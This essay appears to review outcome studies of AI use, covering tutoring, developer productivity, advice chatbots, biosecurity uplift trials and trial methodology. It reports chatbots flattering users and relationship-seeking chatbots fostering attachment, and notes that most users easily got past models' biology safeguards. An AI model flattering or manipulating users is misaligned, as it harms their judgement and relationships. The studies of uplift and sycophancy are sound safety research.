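*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona school programme in which teachers assigned maths problems for students to solve with an AI tutor. Half of the 6,000 students did at least two problems a week, and their year-end scores were 0.11 standard deviations higher than those of similar students who did fewer. Students were not randomly assigned to do more problems, so the more motivated students may have done more. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports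 a trial in which students whose teachers had an AI assistant felt less motivated, and those with weaker teachers scored lower in their final exams.

Withholding answers seems to matter less than the Turkish experiment suggested. Khanmigo withholds them, and students mostly ignored it. Gemini rarely gave direct solutions in Sierra Leone (2.1% of its messages), but only 5% of the conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer. Withholding answers probably matters most when students are trying to finish an assignment quickly.

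Students can also learn to use an unrestricted chatbot better. In a Chilean econometrics course, emails that encouraged students to use a course chatbot raised reported use but not midterm results. Before the final exam, other emails explained how to use it as a tutor, for example by asking it for practice questions or for one step at a time. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* reports that students assigned to receive this advice scored 0.22 standard deviations higher.

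Even with a well-designed tutor, success during practice is an unreliable guide to later test scores. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) required some middle-school students to get three answers in a row right before moving on. More of them did so, but the rule alone did not improve their scores on a later test. Students who had both the rule and AI help after mistakes had the most promising later scores, though the gain was only marginally significant.

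Teaching that raises average scores can also widen the gap between students. In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation of initial maths skill. A student who started one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45 standard deviations, and one who started equally far below it would gain about 0.06. This is a concern for anyone hoping to use AI tutors to help struggling pupils catch up.

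These comparisons can't show which feature matters most, because the trials differed in almost everything, including the students' age and the quality of the lessons they would otherwise have had. Qualified teachers are scarce in much of Sierra Leone, so a tutor may have been able to help more there. A trial that varied one feature at a time in the same schools would be much more informative than another comparison of AI with no AI.

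### Developers who felt faster

The best-known gap between reported and measured benefit at work comes from a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source software projects they knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and for each one METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

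The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

The developers may have confused effort with time, since waiting for a chatbot is less tiring than writing code. They also spent time reviewing and correcting AI output, and accepted less than half of the code it generated. The projects had high standards, many of them unwritten, and the developers already knew the code well enough to work without much help. The result is therefore not a good estimate of how AI would affect a beginner or someone starting a new project.

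METR's first study is also out of date. METR began a larger study with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the real speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand.

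This can hide most of a benefit, especially when AI is most useful to the developer. Suppose she has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, five of them take half an hour and the other five still take two hours. Her total falls from 20 hours to 12.5, a saving of 37.5%. But if she withholds four of the five faster tasks from the study, the total for the remaining six falls from 12 hours to 10.5, a saving of 12.5%.

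Working time is also harder to measure now because developers often give a task to an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps by itself, and do something else while it runs. The hours they record then depend on what they count as working on the task. METR's first study remains good evidence that people can misjudge their own speed, but not that AI slows developers down today.

Self-reports are sometimes fairly accurate. Contractor and Reyes asked their students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their test scores. Students who had used AI gave estimates close to the measured effect, while those who hadn't used it overestimated the effect. But experience doesn't guarantee a good estimate, since METR's developers were still wrong after dozens of hours of practice.

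### Reproducing research papers

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found a much clearer gain on the narrower task of rerunning a published study's code to see if it gives the published result. Five of the researchers took part. They tried to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers in 50 sessions of up to three hours each, half with an agent running GPT-5.4 and half without AI.

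Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with the agent, so the agent cut the time by about half. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the time limit and none of the agent sessions did. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did everything after the initial setup without help. If the person was free to do something else during that time, her own working time must have fallen by much more than half.

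The study measured speed and did not check whether the reproductions were correct. An agent that quickly produced a plausible but wrong number would have counted as a success. All five participants had master's degrees in data science and knew which condition they were in. The study is good evidence that the agent saves skilled people time on this kind of task, but weaker evidence that using it makes scientific results more reliable.

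As in education, doing better work with AI does not necessarily make a person more skilled. Contractor and Reyes summarise four studies that tested workers without AI after they had worked with it. One found signs of learning among customer-support staff, and another found that adults with less education kept some of their gains. In the third, senior patent lawyers improved but junior ones did not. In the fourth, developers who had used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test about it. The results for junior lawyers and developers are a problem for employers who expect beginners to learn on the job, even if those beginners do excellent work with AI.

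### Following advice without feeling better

There are fewer trials of personal advice, and they are more recent. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, note that randomised trials of how AI affects people remain rare because they cost so much. Rating the safety of a chatbot's replies is far cheaper, but it only shows whether the advice avoids certain mistakes.

The UK AI Security Institute ran one of the largest such trials in 2025, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Some had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and others chatted with it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies.

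The 75% figure is self-reported, and some of those people would have done the same thing without the chatbot, so it is an upper limit on how often the conversation changed what people did. The advice might also have helped in ways that a general measure of well-being doesn't pick up. For example, someone who finally sees a dentist has made a good decision but may be no happier two weeks later. A 20-minute conversation is also short compared with everything else that happens in someone's life over two weeks.

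In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested longer use by asking 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or talked to it and whether they discussed personal matters. People who used it more tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But the researchers did not control how long people used it, so heavy use may have caused loneliness or resulted from it. The trial also couldn't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

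Kirk and colleagues came closer to separating enjoyment from benefit in month-long experiments published in 2025. They varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions more at first. That enjoyment faded over the month, but their attachment grew and they became more inclined to seek out AI companionship. The researchers found no discernible improvement in their psychological or social health. A company that judged the chatbot by how often people came back would have missed this lack of benefit.

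Flattery can also make ratings and outcomes diverge. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people talked about their conflicts with other people to a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its answers higher and trusted it more, but they were also surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. The researchers measured intentions and did not track how the conflicts ended. Even so, a developer who trains a model on user ratings has reason to worry that it will learn to please people in ways that harm their friendships.

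### Where the benchmarks pointed the right way

Among these studies, the benchmark was most useful for reproducing papers. The agent and setting that Nadgir and colleagues used had scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench v1.1, which tests the same kind of task, and the agent usually completed the real task alone too. When the user wants the finished product and the model can do the whole job, a person has few chances to lose the benefit. However, the score depended on the whole system, and the same model's accuracy was only 51.3% with different software around it and a lower setting.

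Coding benchmarks were poor predictors of how much AI would help the developers in METR's 2025 trial. The benchmarks check whether new code passes a set of tests, while the developers had to meet their projects' standards and were already very quick at doing so. Benchmark scores didn't measure how much time the developers would spend checking and repairing the AI's work. Agents that need less correction should narrow the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness in practice, and METR's later estimates suggest that it is narrowing.

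In education, a benchmark of maths questions can show whether a tutor is likely to teach mistakes, which was a problem with GPT-4 in Turkey. But a tutor that can solve a problem may not be able to get a 12-year-old to try it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and scores the AI by how much the students learn. On material for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains.

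That agrees with *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British trial with 165 pupils. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and approved 76.4% with almost no changes. Pupils who received these messages did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. In both studies, though, tutoring was already part of the arrangement, so no one could have predicted from their results that students in Tennessee would not use the tutor in most of the sessions where they made mistakes.

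Personal advice has no comparable benchmark, since nobody can write an answer key for whether to leave a job. Developers can rate replies for safety or ask users if they were pleased, but people in these trials followed advice, enjoyed a chatbot or trusted it without measurable gains in well-being. The only direct test of personal advice is still to ask people how they are weeks later and compare them with people who had no such conversation.

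## The same tiers applied to dangerous assistance

A chatbot that helps a student plan a biology experiment might also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Researchers who study this danger use much the same methods as those who test tutors and medical tools. They try to measure how much more harm a person could do with the AI's help than without it, so a larger effect means a greater danger.

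*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this harmful capability uplift, meaning the gain over conventional tools such as web search. A model that repeats a dangerous fact from a library book may look alarming in a test, but it gives little or no uplift. The paper measures uplift by dividing people's performance with the AI by their performance without it. This ratio can mislead if reported without the underlying rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, but the second adds a hundred times as many successes.

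| Tier | Question about dangerous assistance | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two, answer accuracy | Does the model know things that would help an attacker? | Benchmarks of the model alone |
| Three, user judgement | Do people give better answers or write better plans with it than with web search? | Experiments on computers |
| Four, user decision | Do people then succeed at practical work they would otherwise fail at? | Laboratory trials with safer stand-in tasks |
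| Five, outcome | Does someone come to harm who otherwise wouldn't have? | Forecasts |
| Six, societal effect | Do precautions prevent more harm than they cause? | Estimates of both |

Nobody can ethically run an experiment at tier five. Even at tier four, researchers have to use tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and they can't be sure how well success at those tasks predicts success at the dangerous ones.

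### Questions and written plans

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Until then, developers could cite poor benchmark scores as evidence that their models posed little danger. They can no longer do so, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because a novice may not know what to ask or how to use the answer.

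In most early experiments, volunteers wrote plans, which experts then graded. Vaccaro and colleagues list several. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and the ratio of scores with AI to scores without it was 0.94. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, it was 1.15. Chance could explain both results. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without it, a statistically significant difference. Better models may explain the increase, but the tasks and scoring also differed, and Anthropic's published account didn't give the number of participants.

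*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had a large effect on novices' accuracy. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI as well. The paper describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4.

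Six of the eight sets used the same ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI. They answered many questions, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. The other 47 participants had science backgrounds, could program, and usually did one long task each.

The best models working alone often did better than the people using them. On one benchmark, the best model scored 60.5% and its human users 42.2%. The same gap limited the benefit of chatbots in the Oxford study, but here it is a concern because uplift could grow just from people learning to use existing models better. The models' safeguards were little obstacle, and 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

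Amazon ran a much larger planning study, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using either web search or an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. The share of AI-assisted plans they rated as showing expert-level instruction ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. But the model improved plans enough to meet the study's criteria for material uplift only in the radiological domain.

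To meet those criteria, an improvement had to be at least 10% of the scoring range, be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. Such strict criteria protect against false alarms but make it easier to miss a real danger. For that reason, Vaccaro and colleagues warn against relying on corrections for multiple comparisons in safety studies.

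### Novices in a laboratory

Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may fail to carry out even a good written plan. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five with AI completed a routine procedure on their first attempt, as did one of the five without it. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

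Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a far larger trial. In summer 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no scientific instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

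Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Both groups did much worse than experts had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median predictions were 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists among them were the furthest off, predicting 40% with AI and 30% without.

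The other measures were more favourable to the AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, they added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, is also consistent with no effect or a modest reduction in success.

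### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

Zhang's and Hong's studies tested models from about the same time, so their results may mean that AI helps with knowledge but not with practical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

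But lack of practical skill doesn't explain the whole result. Growing cells requires careful handling, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks and that only expert judgement takes years.

The models' advice was also often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from Hong's trial. One task began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 AI users as having chosen correctly, but many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt, and 12 completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part was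 therefore 12 of 29 (41%) rather than 12 of 56 (21%).

The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so correct advice might not have helped the others as much. Still, much of the failure came from a problem that better models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

The null result could also be due to chance. By the sample-size formula used for the medical trials, detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for safety studies instead of the usual 80%, which would raise the number to about 530 per group. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, at which 75 people per group would have been enough.

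The trial is more informative about very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues say safety studies should be able to detect, for example, a fivefold increase, and the interval's upper limit of 2.62 is well below that. So Hong's trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make typical novices five times as likely to succeed at these tasks, but weak evidence against a doubling. It can't rule out a larger effect from current models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The most useful next study would be a larger repeat with current models.

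### Why weaker evidence can justify a precaution

Someone who claims that an AI tutor helps students should have to show that it does, because a school that buys a useless tutor wastes money and teaching time. With dangerous assistance, missing a real effect is the worse mistake. Suppose that restricting a harmless model loses 1 point, mostly in blocked research, while restricting a dangerous one prevents a loss of 99 points. Using the treatment threshold from the headache example, the restriction is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. If a school loses 1 point on a tutor that fails and gains 2 on one that works, buying the tutor is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 33%.

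A high benchmark score or a set of improved plans could reasonably raise the estimated chance of danger above 1%. The same kind of evidence would rarely show that a product improves people's lives, because people can lose the benefit at any later step.

A school cares about its students in general, while a safety evaluator may care most about the few people who could do the most with a model. If 1% of novices would benefit enormously from AI, a group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including none of them. Even if one took part, the group's average would barely change.

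Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results of Hong's trial. If a repeat with newer models found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median would be 0.7%. Even an extra 0.4 percentage points in the probability of a $1 trillion loss adds $4 billion to the expected loss. These forecasts are opinions rather than measurements, and they varied widely. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%.

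This reasoning can justify too many restrictions. If any suspicion were enough to justify one, no study could ever lift it, and people doing useful work in medicine would be hindered. The evidence required should therefore depend on the precaution, since filtering a narrow set of requests hinders much less useful work than withholding a model altogether. Developers can also commit in advance to how they will interpret results, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks them to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

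### How developers use the results

Amazon used its planning study to decide what to fix before release. After finding material uplift in the radiological domain, it retrained the model and updated its content filter. When it repeated the tests, the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is similar to a hospital setting a standard for a new device, except that the AI system passes if it doesn't help the user.

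According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it did not reach the higher threshold for new ones. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

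One response is to give different users different access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos.

Developers still rely heavily on tests without human users. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI used for its latest model. In one, the model predicted which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments would support, and in another it did simulated laboratory work. Such tests can reveal new abilities early but don't measure uplift.

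A small human study can also be falsely reassuring. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning exercise that compared novices using its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, citing the small sample and an outlier, but these only make the result uncertain. The comparison with Kimi K3 can help show whether releasing Beam adds to the existing danger, but measuring the uplift from either model requires a control group without AI.

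The decision also depends on whether a developer can reverse it. METR notes that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers if a later trial reveals a problem, but some releases can't be undone. It recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because developers need time to reduce false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but kept barring higher-risk work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

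## Running outcome studies while models keep changing

A trial can take a year or more from enrolling its first participant to publishing results, and by then the company has usually replaced the model. Developers can then dismiss a disappointing result by saying the new model is better, while critics can object that a good result is for a model nobody uses any more. Several of the trials described earlier have this problem.

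| Trial | Participants enrolled | Results published | AI tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford volunteers with medical cases | August to October 2024 | February 2026 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| Novices in a biology laboratory | Summer 2025 | February 2026 | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| AI Consult in Kenya, randomised trial | April to July 2025 | 2026 | GPT-4o |
| MASAI breast screening | 2021 and 2022 | 2026 | Transpara 1.7 |

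The Oxford results appeared 16 months after the last volunteer took part. The original GPT-5 was due to be available for the same length of time, from its release in August 2025 to its scheduled retirement in December 2026, according to Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*. They counted how often the abstracts of biomedical papers named any of 50 common models. For 42% of these mentions, the company had withdrawn the model before the paper came out or was due to do so within two years. A third of the papers that named Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

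Researchers can shorten some of this delay by posting results before a journal accepts them, but faster publication doesn't shorten the follow-up period. The MASAI researchers, for example, had to wait two years to count interval cancers.

### Ways to keep a trial relevant

One option is to use the same version throughout a study. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) describes tests of TrialGPT 2.0, which matches patients to clinical trials. For most tests, the researchers fixed the code, prompts, underlying model, settings and list of trials in advance. In one test on new patients, the list of trials changed every week, so they used the current list for each case and recorded the rest of the setup. They recommend treating any substantial change as a new version that needs retesting before clinical use.

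Testing a fixed version gives a clear result about a system that may soon be withdrawn. In January 2026, a month before the Oxford results appeared, OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT (notice cited in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). Programmers could still use GPT-4o through the API that summer, so a researcher could have repeated the experiment, but not with the product that patients were using. Researchers can keep their own copy of a model if its developer lets people download it.

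Another option is to randomise access to a service and let the company update it as usual. The result then describes what a school or clinic gets by subscribing. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the comparison can stay fair if each update reaches everyone with access at the same time, but becomes unreliable if some participants get it before others.

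Short trials can also be repeated as the service changes. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested Medly, an AI tutor for science, with 929 students in English secondary schools. For four weeks, students spent about half an hour a week either using Medly or revising the same topic with anything else they liked. The Medly group then averaged 13.95 out of 35 and the other group 11.39, after adjustment for earlier scores, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.48).

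Harrison and colleagues call this result provisional. They plan to repeat such trials with new versions, topics and schools, and to look at the whole spread of results. That works for outcomes that appear quickly, but a four-week trial is too short to show whether students do better in their final exams, however often it is repeated.

Researchers can also add new versions of a model to a running trial. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) summarises a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to update models during a trial, under the trial's rules and with continuous monitoring. Researchers could randomly assign new participants to the old version, the new version or the control condition. They should compare each version with control participants who joined in the same period, because the tools available to the control group change too.

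*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) explains how researchers can sometimes reuse part of an old trial. Suppose an old and a new program both sort patients into high and low risk, and they put 900 of every 1,000 patients in the same group. Researchers can reuse the outcomes of those 900, because their doctors saw the same result the new program would have given. They can then recruit mainly new patients whom the two programs sort differently. This method assumes that the patients, the treatments and the doctors' reactions haven't changed. It suits a risk score better than a chatbot, which seldom gives the same answer twice.

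Companies and health services often introduce a product in phases because they can't give it to everyone at once. If they randomise the order, the clinics still waiting can serve as a control group at little extra cost. If they start with the most enthusiastic clinics, the comparison will probably make the product look better than it is. Either way, the control group disappears once everyone has the product, so slow effects are hard to measure.

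Finally, researchers can study the steps between the answer and the outcome, some of which may change more slowly than the models. Harrison and colleagues similarly argue that a tutor's model and interface may change quickly, but functions such as giving feedback on mistakes are more stable. In the invented case of the 100 urgent patients, a trial could measure how many people describe their symptoms fully, adopt the advice and act on it. Researchers could then put a new model's accuracy into the same calculation.

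These percentages can change, though. A model that asks better questions will get fuller descriptions, and in Kenya, coaching and faster software changed how clinicians responded to alerts from the same model. But remeasuring one of these steps in a small study costs far less than measuring patients' health in a new trial.

### Problems from 16 practitioners

Paskov and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND or at universities, interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 who had run or were running trials of how AI access affects human performance. The trials ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees were at American institutions and only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies run their own trials.

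The practitioners worried about models changing without notice. One, who worked on cybersecurity, saw what seemed to be the same model start refusing many more requests. The proposed remedy is for developers to guarantee access to a fixed, labelled version until the study ends. This depends on the developer's goodwill, and an independent researcher may have little power to insist on such a guarantee.

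Baselines also shift, because AI keeps spreading into ordinary tools and people get better at using it. Paskov and colleagues recommend specifying which tools the control group has and agreeing on standard sets of tools for common settings. Even then, a large total gain can go unnoticed across a series of trials. Suppose each new model raises people's success rate by 5 percentage points, and each trial's control group uses the previous model. Five trials in a row will each show a gain of 5 points, while the success rate rises by 25 points overall. Where the total gain matters, as it does for dangerous assistance, a trial needs a second control group whose tools stay the same across trials.

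Users differ in their skill with AI, and that skill changes over time. One practitioner expected a novice to get little from AI at first, but perhaps much more after six months of practice. Researchers can measure skill beforehand, balance the groups on it, or give everyone some training. Training makes the groups more alike but may make them less like the public, so it is better for studying what people could do with a model than what they do now.

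People in the control group may use AI anyway, whereas people in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, and 30% of the control group use it secretly. The control group's success rate is then 53%, and the measured gain falls from 10 percentage points to 7.

Researchers can block websites, restrict laptops and schedule the two groups separately to keep the control group from using AI. They can also offer an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit to using AI and have their data excluded. But excluding them can introduce a new bias. If the people who cheated found the task hardest, the remaining control group will look more able than the full group was. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and correct for the difference in AI use separately.

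None of this helps if people refuse to join the control group, as many of METR's developers did. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks also affected who took part.

### Five kinds of validity

The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, rest on five principles. Four are kinds of validity with a long history in social science, and the fifth concerns whether other people can check the work. The Medly trial illustrates all five.

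| Principle | Question | In the Medly trial |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the measure capture what matters? | The test followed the exam syllabus but was not a standard exam |
| Internal validity | Did the AI cause the difference? | Assignment was random, but 28% of the Medly group and 33% of the control group missed the final test |
| External validity | Where else does the result hold? | The schools were already using Medly |
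| Statistical conclusion validity | Is the effect distinguishable from chance, and how large is it? | The interval runs from 0.18 to 0.48 standard deviations |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can others check and repeat the work? | Readers have to ask for the data and code |

A strength in one row can't make up for a weakness in another. If weaker students dropped out of the Medly group and stronger ones out of the control group, the study would overestimate Medly's effect, and a narrow confidence interval would make that estimate look more reliable than it is.

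Some of the most important guidelines limit researchers' freedom to choose a favorable result. Researchers should publicly register their plan and name one main outcome before the experiment begins. They should measure participants' ability and experience with AI before assigning them to groups. The control group should get the same interface without the AI, so that the effects of a better layout aren't attributed to the model. Researchers should also look for harms, such as loss of skill, and report any they find, even if they aren't statistically significant.

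The guidelines also supply a template for stating a result. For Medly, the result would be roughly that among 13- to 15-year-olds at English schools already using Medly, assignment to the tutor raised scores on a 35-mark science test by 2.56 marks (95% interval 1.39 to 3.73) over four weeks, compared with self-directed revision, and that any broader claim, such as "AI tutoring works", needs more evidence.

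According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines are better. Small teams may also find the 33 requirements hard to meet.

### The case for and against a threshold of 0.005

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. The guidelines lower this threshold to 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because the field is young and early false results could shape later research and policy. A higher threshold may be enough for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

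Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials, each with 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.05, and AI makes a real difference in 100 of them. They detect 80 of the real effects and report 45 false ones, so 36% of their positive results are wrong. At a threshold of 0.005, with the same number of participants, they report four or five false effects, about 8% of the positive results, but detect only 50 of the real ones.

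Each trial needs about 70% more people to keep 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05. For an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, in the middle of the range the guidelines suggest for planning, the number rises from about 130 to 220 per group. The median study in the RAND interviews had 110 people in total. If they were split evenly into two groups, the study would have a 45% chance of detecting such an effect at 0.05 and a 17% chance at 0.005.

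Larger trials also take longer to recruit, so the stricter threshold makes the obsolescence problem worse. The threshold is a poor fit for studies of dangerous assistance, where missing a real effect is usually worse than reporting a false one.

For repeated short trials, applying the threshold to the combined evidence makes more sense. Medly's chemistry trial found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations with an interval from 0.06 to 0.58, which implies a p-value of about 0.015. That result alone would miss the stricter threshold, but the combined result for the three subjects passes easily. The threshold is probably less useful than the guidelines' other advice, which is to report exact p-values and describe evidence as suggestive or strong instead of sorting results into successes and failures.

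### Being offered the AI and using it

Suppose 1,000 students get access to an AI tutor and 1,000 don't. Only 200 of those with access use it. 620 students with access pass the final exam, compared with 600 without.

The effect of being offered the tutor is 2 percentage points. If the offer made no difference to students who ignored the tutor, all 20 extra passes came from the 200 users, so the effect of using it is 20 ÷ 200, or 10 points. Researchers call the first figure the intention-to-treat effect and the second the complier-average causal effect. Under the guidelines, the first is the main result and the second is a check on it.

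Comparing users directly with non-users would overstate the tutor's effect. Suppose 160 of the 200 users passed (80%), as did 460 of the 800 students who didn't use it (57.5%). The difference is 22.5 points, but 140 of the 200 users would have passed anyway, so the true effect of use is 10 points. The other 12.5 points come from differences between the students who use a tutor and those who don't.

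If some of the control group also use the tutor, the divisor is the difference in use between the groups. If 20% of the group offered the tutor and 5% of the control group use it, a gain of 2 points from the offer implies an effect of 2 ÷ 0.15, or about 13 points. This correction keeps everyone in the analysis, including people who did not follow their assignment.

A school deciding whether to buy the tutor needs the 2-point effect of offering it. A developer can learn more from the 10-point effect of using it, which suggests that the tutor works and that low use is the problem. If a new version attracts more users, the effect of use may also apply to that version better than the effect of the offer. It won't apply exactly, because the new users may be less motivated than the first 200 and benefit less.

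### First use and repeated use

An AI's effect can also change as people get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this. It defines four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Twenty weeks into a trial, four groups of doctors assess similar patients.

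| Experience with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Have it today for the first time | 78% |
| Have had it for all 20 weeks | 74% |
| Had it until today, now working without it | 66% |

The immediate effect is 78 − 70, or 8 points. The habituation effect is 74 − 78, or −4, so half the benefit has worn off. They add up to the global effect of 4 points, which is the benefit a hospital gets from the AI after 20 weeks. The skilling effect is 66 − 70, or −4, so the doctors have become worse at working alone. A one-day experiment would show only the 8-point gain.

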